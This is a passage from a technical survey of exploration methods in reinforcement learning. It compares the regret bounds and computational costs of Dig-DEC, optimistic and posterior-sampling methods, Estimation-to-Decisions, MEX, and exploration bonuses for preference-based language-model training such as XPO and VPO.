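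The value of a policy is then the sum, over steps and features, of each feature's average amount times its current price. To predict this value for any prices, the learner needs only dH averages, or 30 for three features and ten steps. It can check a candidate's predictions by treating each feature in turn as the reward. For instance, if a candidate predicts how much energy a policy will use, the learner can compare that prediction with the energy used in the trajectory, without using any prices.

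The actual rewards therefore enter only through the posterior in the KL term, so the information gain is essential here. Consider a bandit with ten arms, where the adversary picks one arm at random to give a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The Bellman error is always 0 because there are no dynamics to learn, and regularization is also 0 if the learner's beliefs are uniform. Every decision has an expected regret of 0.9, so without the information gain the coefficient would be at least 0.9 for every γ. But one pull reveals an average of 0.325 nats of information about the best arm, which offsets the regret once γ is above 2.8.

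With these assumptions, Liu and colleagues obtained the first sublinear regret bounds for value-based learning with adversarial rewards and bandit feedback in hybrid bilinear classes, and in Bellman-complete problems with small coverability. (The learner still uses the model class to compute posteriors, although the bounds don't depend on |𝓜|.)

The bounds are weak, with exponents of T between 3/4 and 13/15. For coverable problems, where d bounds both the number of features and the coverability, the bound exceeds T for the first 25 billion episodes when d = 5, H = 10 and log|Φ| = 20, even ignoring constant factors. A value of 20 is modest because log|Φ| includes the logarithm of the number of policies.

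Assuming that the reward features are known is restrictive. If the learner must find the reward features of a low-rank decision process among many candidates, log|Φ| grows polynomially with the number of candidates. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which first explores without rewards to learn the features, has regret that grows only logarithmically with that number.

### A worthless arm that reveals the model

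Liu and colleagues also claim an advantage for Dig-DEC when rewards are fixed, and support this claim with a three-armed bandit with two possible models. Let Δ = 1/(16√T) and ε < Δ.

| Arm | Reward under M₁ | Reward under M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with probability 1/2 − Δ, else 0 | 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ, else 0 |
| 2 | 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ, else 0 | 1 with probability 1/2 − Δ, else 0 |
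| 3 | 0 or ε, with equal probability | always ε/2 |

Arm 3 is nearly worthless, but a single pull identifies the model: a reward of exactly ε/2 means M₂, and anything else means M₁.

Optimistic Estimation-to-Decisions with squared error never pulls arm 3. The arm's mean is ε/2 under both models, so the divergence there is 0, and shifting its probability to the other arms lowers regret and adds information. That leaves two arms whose means differ by 2Δ. When T is a million rounds, the difference is 0.000125, which is too small to detect reliably in that many rounds. Always playing the wrong arm would give a regret of 125. A standard calculation shows that any learner restricted to these two arms has a regret of at least 54 under one of the two models, and both figures grow as √T.

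Dig-DEC pulls arm 3 in the first round. Starting from uniform beliefs, this pull gives log 2 ≈ 0.69 units of information and adds about 0.5 to the regret, so it is worthwhile for every γ ≥ 1. The posterior then puts all its weight on the true model, and the learner plays the best arm from then on, so the total loss is below 1 for any T.

This difference has little to do with optimism. Both models have the same best value, 1/2 + Δ, so the bonus changes nothing, and the optimistic and plain min-max problems are identical. Plain Estimation-to-Decisions with squared error would also ignore arm 3, because both versions use a divergence that depends only on the mean.

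The optimistic and plain DEC agree up to constants under squared Hellinger distance, which is at its maximum of 2 for arm 3. With this distance, optimistic Estimation-to-Decisions also pulls arm 3 in the first round for any γ above about 1/2. A likelihood-based estimator then rules out the wrong model immediately. The min-max problem still includes that model, so the learner occasionally returns to arm 3, which adds about √T/(32γ) to the regret. Over a million rounds, this is 31 for γ = 1 and about 0.03 for γ = √T. Dig-DEC avoids this loss because its regularization gives the adversary an infinite penalty for choosing a model that the data have ruled out.

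Information-directed sampling would also find the arm. With even prior odds, it pulls arm 3 with probability about 2Δ in each round until it has pulled it once, and it loses about 1 in total.

The example therefore shows the value of distributional information, and Dig-DEC contributes a way to use it in value-based learning. Its estimation error in that setting depends on log|Φ| rather than on log|𝓜|, as it would with Hellinger distance. It is less clear how often this helps in practice, because the learner in the example must know the exact shape of the noise and measure rewards more finely than ε, which is below 0.00007 for a million rounds. Measurement noise much larger than ε would make arm 3 nearly as uninformative as it appears under squared error.

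## What each method has to compute

Regret bounds count rounds of interaction and ignore the computation inside each round, which often determines whether a method is practical. Every learner has to fit models to data, so researchers usually assume an *oracle*, a subroutine that solves a standard fitting problem, and ask what else the method needs. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) defines an algorithm as *oracle-efficient* if it is correct and computationally efficient when it can call the oracle. The oracle itself may be easy or hard to build. For linear functions it is ridge regression, which takes little compute. For neural networks it is gradient descent, which often works but, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, has no worst-case guarantee.

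### Searching a confidence set

The optimistic decision rule needs the highest predicted reward over all plausible models and all decisions. This is already hard in some linear bandits. Suppose the decisions are all vectors a with d coordinates between −1 and 1. A learner that knew θ could find the best decision immediately, by matching the sign of each coordinate of θ. LinUCB instead has to maximize

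⟨θ̂, a⟩ + β·√(aᵀ Σ⁻¹ a)

where θ̂ is the estimate and Σ is the matrix that records past decisions. If θ̂ is 0, only the second term matters, and it is largest at a corner of the cube. Finding that corner is as hard as max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, because Σ can encode any network. For d = 30 the cube has about a billion corners.

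The learner can avoid the search by replacing the ellipsoid around θ̂ with a coarser confidence set, a polytope with 2d corners. It then only has to match signs once per corner, or 60 times for d = 30. The polytope must be wider by a factor of √d to contain the ellipsoid, and the regret bound grows by the same factor.

A similar approach works in reinforcement learning with few states. The learner keeps a separate confidence interval for each state-action pair and computes optimistic values backwards from the last step, adding a bonus at each pair. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Maximize to Explore* that efficient algorithms of this type exist for tabular problems and for linear decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

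GOLF and OMLE can't work backwards in this way, because their confidence sets constrain all steps jointly. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, describe such searches as non-convex, non-differentiable constrained problems. They cite a 2018 result by Dann, Jiang and others on decision processes with rich observations, which shows that standard oracles are not enough to efficiently run OLIVE, the optimistic algorithm that Jiang and colleagues introduced together with the Bellman rank. OLIVE's search is NP-hard even in the tabular case, where there are few enough states to list. Other algorithms solve tabular problems in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from global optimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* presents elimination by Bellman rank as more promising when the regressions are convex, but in the tabular case the regressions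 are trivial and the search is still hard.

### Drawing a model, or weighing every decision

Posterior sampling draws one model according to the weights and then finds the best decision for that model. In the linear example with a normal prior and normal noise, the posterior is also normal, so the learner can draw θ with a few matrix operations and find the best decision by matching signs. Posterior sampling is therefore fast in the same example where LinUCB has to solve max-cut, although for a fixed unknown θ its standard guarantee is again worse than LinUCB's by a factor of about √d. With general model classes, the learner has to compute the weight of every model or use an approximate sampler.

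The feel-good bonus takes away part of this advantage. The best value under a model is a maximum over decisions, and adding it can split a distribution with one peak into many. With a single parameter θ, decisions between −1 and 1, and an estimate of 0 after n observations, the weights become proportional to

exp( −nθ²/2 + w·|θ| )

for a bonus of weight w. They peak at both w/n and −w/n. In d dimensions there can be 2^d peaks, and samplers that move in small steps may stay near one of them for a very long time.

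Information-directed sampling needs the expected regret and the expected information of every decision. Computing the expected information takes the most computation, because it requires the posterior after every possible observation. The last step is easy by comparison, because Russo and Van Roy showed that some distribution over at most two decisions attains the minimum ratio. For 1,000 decisions, the learner has to check 499,500 pairs.

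### Solving the min-max problem

For finitely many decisions and models, the min-max problem of Estimation-to-Decisions is a linear program. The learner looks for the smallest v, and a distribution p, such that for every model M

Σ_π p(π) · [ f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) − γ·D^π(M̂ ‖ M) ] ≤ v

The optimization problem has one unknown for each decision and one constraint for each model. With 1,000 decisions and 10,000 models, it has 10 million coefficients, which is manageable. But when each decision is a policy, the problem is infeasible even with ten states, ten steps and two actions, because there are 2^100 policies.

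Closed forms avoid the program in some cases. SquareCB's inverse gap weighting needs one regression estimate and a short calculation for each action. For tabular decision processes, Foster, Kakade and colleagues reduced the set of policies first. For every step h, state s and action a, the learner finds the policy π that maximizes

d_h^π(s,a) / ( 2HSA + γ·[ f^M̂(π_M̂) − f^M̂(π) ] )

where d_h^π(s,a) is now the probability, under the estimated model M̂, that π visits the pair. This favours policies that reach the pair often without giving up much predicted reward, and linear programming can find them. The learner then applies inverse gap weighting to the resulting policies. In the example there are 200 of these instead of 2^100.

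The randomized versions, including E2D.Opt, also need a distribution over the whole class, which Foster and colleagues consider intractable for most classes of interest. Even with 1,000 decisions and 10,000 models, the information term involves 10^11 divergences, one for each decision and each pair of models. In Dig-DEC, the learner also has to choose its beliefs and compute posteriors under the adversary's distributions.

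### Maximize to Explore

Liu, Lu and colleagues designed Maximize to Explore (MEX) to do without confidence sets, sampling and min-max problems. In each round, the learner picks

M_t = argmax over M in 𝓜 of { f^M(π_M) − η·Loss_t(M) }

and plays π_{M_t}. Loss_t is the total loss on past data. For models it is the negative log-likelihood, and for value functions it is GOLF's squared Bellman error, with the smallest achievable error subtracted. The weight η stays fixed for the whole run. If η is very large, MEX turns into an ordinary greedy learner. (For some problem classes, the learner collects its data with a separate exploration policy.)

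The sampling algorithm for the generalized eluder coefficient uses this same score, up to a constant factor, with w = 1/η. That algorithm draws a model at random, while MEX takes the model with the highest score. MEX is therefore optimistic in how it estimates the model, and it then plays the decision that is optimal under that estimate. Because the basic version only plays decisions that are optimal under some model, it also fails on the cheating code and decision tree examples.

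The regret proof is short for models with a log-likelihood loss. The score of M_t is at least that of M\*, which gives

f^{M\*}(π_{M\*}) − f^{M_t}(π_t) ≤ η · ( Loss_t(M\*) − Loss_t(M_t) )

By the likelihood inequality behind OMLE, the right side is at most η·(2 log(|𝓜|/δ) − S_t), where S_t is the squared Hellinger error of M_t on past decisions. Let S be the sum of S_t over all rounds. As for the sampling algorithm, the rest of the regret is at most √(dS) ≤ ηS + d/(4η), ignoring lower-order terms, where d is the generalized eluder coefficient. The two terms ηS cancel, leaving

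Reg ≤ 2ηT·log(|𝓜|/δ) + d/(4η)

With the best η, this is √(2dT·log(|𝓜|/δ)). The general theorem also covers value functions, and its bound has the same form with extra factors for the horizon and the size of the loss.

For d = 10, 10,000 models, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, η is about 0.003 and the bound is about 1,660. OMLE would drop every model whose log-likelihood is more than 13.8 below the best. MEX has no cutoff, and a high value can make up for a poor fit. A model that predicts 0.05 more reward than another ties with it if its log-likelihood is 16.6 lower.

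Liu and colleagues stress that this is not the Lagrangian form of the confidence-set problem. The learner sets η in advance, but it would have to solve for a Lagrange multiplier in every round, because the multiplier would depend on the data.

Removing the constraint doesn't make the problem easy in general. In the linear bandit, maximizing over θ first leaves the learner with

⟨θ̂, a⟩ + aᵀ Σ⁻¹ a / (4η)

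which for θ̂ = 0 on the cube is max-cut again. The practical gain is that gradient methods apply directly to a single objective, so a programmer can add the bonus to existing deep reinforcement learning code.

### How MEX did on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues did this with two standard algorithms, TD3 and MBPO, and tested the modified versions in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The value-based version adds a term to TD3 that raises the estimated value of the current policy's actions relative to random ones. The model-based version changes only how MBPO trains its dynamics model, adding a gradient towards models with higher value. In the sparse-reward tasks, a simulated hopper, walker, cheetah or ant receives a reward only when it reaches a target speed or position.

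All results are averages over five random seeds. TD3 failed on many of the sparse tasks, which had target speeds of 3, and adding the bonus greatly improved its performance. The model-based version also beat MBPO on sparse tasks with target speeds of 1 to 1.5. On the standard tasks, the value-based version learned faster than TD3 and reached higher returns. Liu and colleagues present returns as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

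The comparison with MBPO is the cleaner test of the bonus because the bonus is the only difference. Neither baseline has a bonus for high value, so the MuJoCo results don't show how MEX compares with other exploration methods. The weight on the bonus varied by task. In the value-based version it was 0.001 for sparse rewards and 0.0005 for standard ones, and in the model-based version it was 0.0001 for the hopper and 0.001 elsewhere.

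The implementation also departs from the theorem. The theorem uses the total loss, so the bonus's relative weight shrinks as data accumulate. The experiments average the loss over stored data and keep the bonus weight fixed, which is closer to feel-good Thompson sampling, where the bonus counts once per past round. The value-based version also omits the subtracted minimum. This omission matters little in MuJoCo, whose dynamics are deterministic, but could matter in a noisy environment.

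### The same bonus in language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares two responses to a prompt and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is an unknown reward and σ is the logistic function. Training maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. (This β is unrelated to the confidence thresholds.) For a given prompt and reward function, the best policy π satisfies

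β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − V

where V is the best achievable value of the penalized objective. Every policy therefore implies a reward function, up to a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to skip the reward model: it trains the policy so that the implied rewards predict the comparisons.

Online DPO repeats this with comparisons between the current policy's own responses. Xie and colleagues proved that it can fail with only two responses if the reference model rarely produces the better one. With constant probability, every policy in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. This is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) cite 0.01 and 0.02 as the best values of β for InstructGPT, an early model trained with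 human feedback. The comparison is rough because β depends on the scale of the rewards.

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) adds one term to the loss. In each round it compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the reference model, and then finds the policy that minimizes

DPO loss + α·Σ_i log π(ỹ_i)

The new term makes the reference model's responses less likely. This is a form of optimism because, by the identity above, V equals r(ỹ) − β·log(π(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ)), so for a given implied reward, a lower π(ỹ) means a higher V. As in MEX, the learner favours hypotheses that predict a high value and still fit the data. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) writes XPO and two similar methods in this form, as a fitting loss with a bonus for the best achievable value.

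After T comparisons, the best policy that XPO has found is within about

(V_max + R_max) · e^{2R_max} · √(C_cov·log|Π| / T)

of the optimum, up to logarithmic factors. R_max is the range of the rewards, V_max limits how far β·log(π/π_ref) can be from zero, and C_cov is the coverability coefficient for whole responses. The bound has no factor exponential in 1/β, but e^{2R_max} is already about 22,000 for R_max = 5.

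The training problem is still non-convex, even for log-linear policies, so this does not contradict the hardness of global optimism. Xie and colleagues trace the non-convexity to the added term. The objective becomes convex when β is at least on the order of R_max, and for log-linear policies with a suitable α it approaches the usual global optimism as β goes to 0. They expect the objective to become harder to optimize as β shrinks, which is also when deliberate exploration matters most. The method also relies on deterministic transitions. Language models satisfy this because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text.

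The 2025 conference paper is purely theoretical, but the preprint, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), includes a small experiment. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations with and without XPO's new term. With the term, the model scored 29.4 instead of 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 instead of 24.9 on Arena-Hard, which are both chat benchmarks, and 76.0 instead of 72.9 on grade-school mathematics. They warn that changing the random seed can shift chat win rates by three to four points, which is more than either chat gain.

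### Does the added term really explore?

Adding the same constant to every reward raises V without changing the predicted comparisons or the best policy. A bonus on V alone can therefore increase without any exploration. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved that under a KL penalty such a bonus leaves the set of trained policies unchanged. For several other divergences, it pulls the policy towards the reference model.

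They apply this criticism to several methods, including value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), by Cen and colleagues. But *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents VPO as subtracting the expected reward under a fixed calibration policy, which removes the free constant. The calibrated bonus is then, by the identity for V, the average of −β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses from the calibration policy. If the calibration policy is the reference model, this average is XPO's term, and it pushes the learned policy away from the reference. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) similarly describes VPO's online bonus as a negative KL regularizer. The proof is correct for the uncalibrated bonus but doesn't cover XPO or calibrated VPO. Li and colleagues propose their own bonus, which depends explicitly on the reference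 probabilities, and report that its best variant outperforms several earlier methods.

Li and Yan found a different problem, in the choice of which responses to compare. In their first example, response 0 has reward 1 and responses 1 and 2 have reward 0. VPO draws both responses from its current policy. Until VPO has tried response 0, responses 1 and 2 look promising relative to it, so VPO keeps comparing 1 with 2 and learns nothing about 0. With probability at least 0.16, VPO falls short by at least 1/2 in every round from the second to round ½·exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the largest reward VPO allows. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds.

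XPO instead compares responses with those of the reference model, and these comparisons can also be uninformative. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and the learner must choose between responses with rewards 10 and 8. The first loses to the reference response about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000, so the learner needs thousands of comparisons to distinguish them. Li and Yan proved that the number of rounds needed under this sampling scheme can grow exponentially with the reward range. The failure they proved is mild, a loss of at least 0.01 per round with probability at least 1/64, but it shows that a factor like e^{r_max} can't be removed entirely.

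They fix this by comparing responses from the two most recent policies and recalibrating the bonus to the current policy each time. The regret is of order T^{(β+1)/(β+2)} and depends only polynomially on the other parameters. They proved this for a bandit without prompts, where the bound grows with the number of possible responses, so it doesn't yet apply to language models. Another line of work, which *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues, avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in preferences rather than rewards.

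Two other papers suggest that the bonus may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that regret grows only logarithmically in T without it. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which the greedy learner's total regret stays bounded as T grows. These results don't contradict the failure of Online DPO. In the second paper's analysis, the KL penalty keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^{2B/β} of its reference probability, where B bounds the rewards. For B = 1, that factor is about 7 when β = 1 and about 485 million when β = 0.1. The learner's own randomness therefore explores enough when the penalty is strong, but the guarantee may take far too long to become useful when the penalty is weak.

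The newest experiment doesn't settle the question. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compared XPO with INPO, a method for general preferences, and DENPO, which adds exploration and a stabilizing step to INPO. All three started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 20,000 prompts in each of three iterations. XPO improved all four chat scores over the starting model, including one from 34.8 to 47.1, but ordinary preference training would also produce some of that gain. DENPO kept improving at large step sizes where INPO broke down, but this doesn't isolate the effect of exploration because the stabilizing step could also have contributed.

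### Problems that are hard for every method

Some problems need little data but a lot of computation, whichever method the learner uses. One is the bilinear class in which Q\* and V\* are both linear in known features. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. But *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class unless NP = RP, which would mean fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The proof turns a logical formula with at most one solution into a decision process where a good policy reveals the solution. So if NP ≠ RP, any method that learns this class from polynomially many episodes must have a step that takes more than polynomial time.

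Under cryptographic assumptions, a good regression oracle does not remove the obstacle for block Markov decision processes, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024). They constructed problems in which exploring is computationally harder than the matching regression task of predicting labels from observations. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can solve all block problems even with an oracle for that task. In the second construction, an efficient learner can't collect a data set on which the oracle's answer would be informative, so a fake oracle that returns trivial answers would serve it equally well.

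Stronger oracles help. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* identifies regression on pairs of observations as necessary and sufficient for reward-free exploration in block problems, under a mild regularity condition. Restricting the problem class also helps. In 2024, Golowich and Moitra gave a polynomial-time algorithm for linear classes with Bellman completeness, provided the number of actions is constant.

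For language models, the minimum running time depends on how often the base model produces good responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies log-linear policies and learners that access the base model by sampling from it. If good responses appear once in a million samples, the learner has to draw on the order of a million, although the number that need feedback can be small. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, essentially attains this minimum by drawing many responses and requesting feedback on only a few informative ones.

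### Costs side by side

The efficient cases below are those with a polynomial running time, apart from the cost of any oracle listed.

| Method | Problem in each round | Oracle or subroutine | Known efficient cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic decision rule | Highest value over a confidence set | Joint search over models and decisions | Few arms; tabular and linear decision processes, with a bonus at each step |
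| Posterior sampling | One draw, then its best decision | Sampler and planner | Linear rewards with normal noise; small finite classes |
| Feel-good Thompson sampling | The same, from weights that may have many peaks | Sampler and planner | Small finite classes |
| Information-directed sampling | Lowest ratio of squared regret to information | Posterior expectations for every decision | Few arms with simple priors |
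| SquareCB | Inverse gap weighting | Online regression | Contextual bandits with few actions |
| Estimation-to-Decisions | Min-max over decision distributions and models | Online estimation and a min-max solver | Few arms; tabular decision processes |
| E2D.Opt | The same, with a distribution over the class | Randomized estimator and a min-max solver | Small finite sets of models and decisions |
| MEX | Value minus η times loss | Joint optimizer, in practice gradient descent | Few arms with linear rewards; small finite classes |
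| XPO | DPO loss plus one term | Gradient descent on a non-convex loss | Log-linear policies with a large β |
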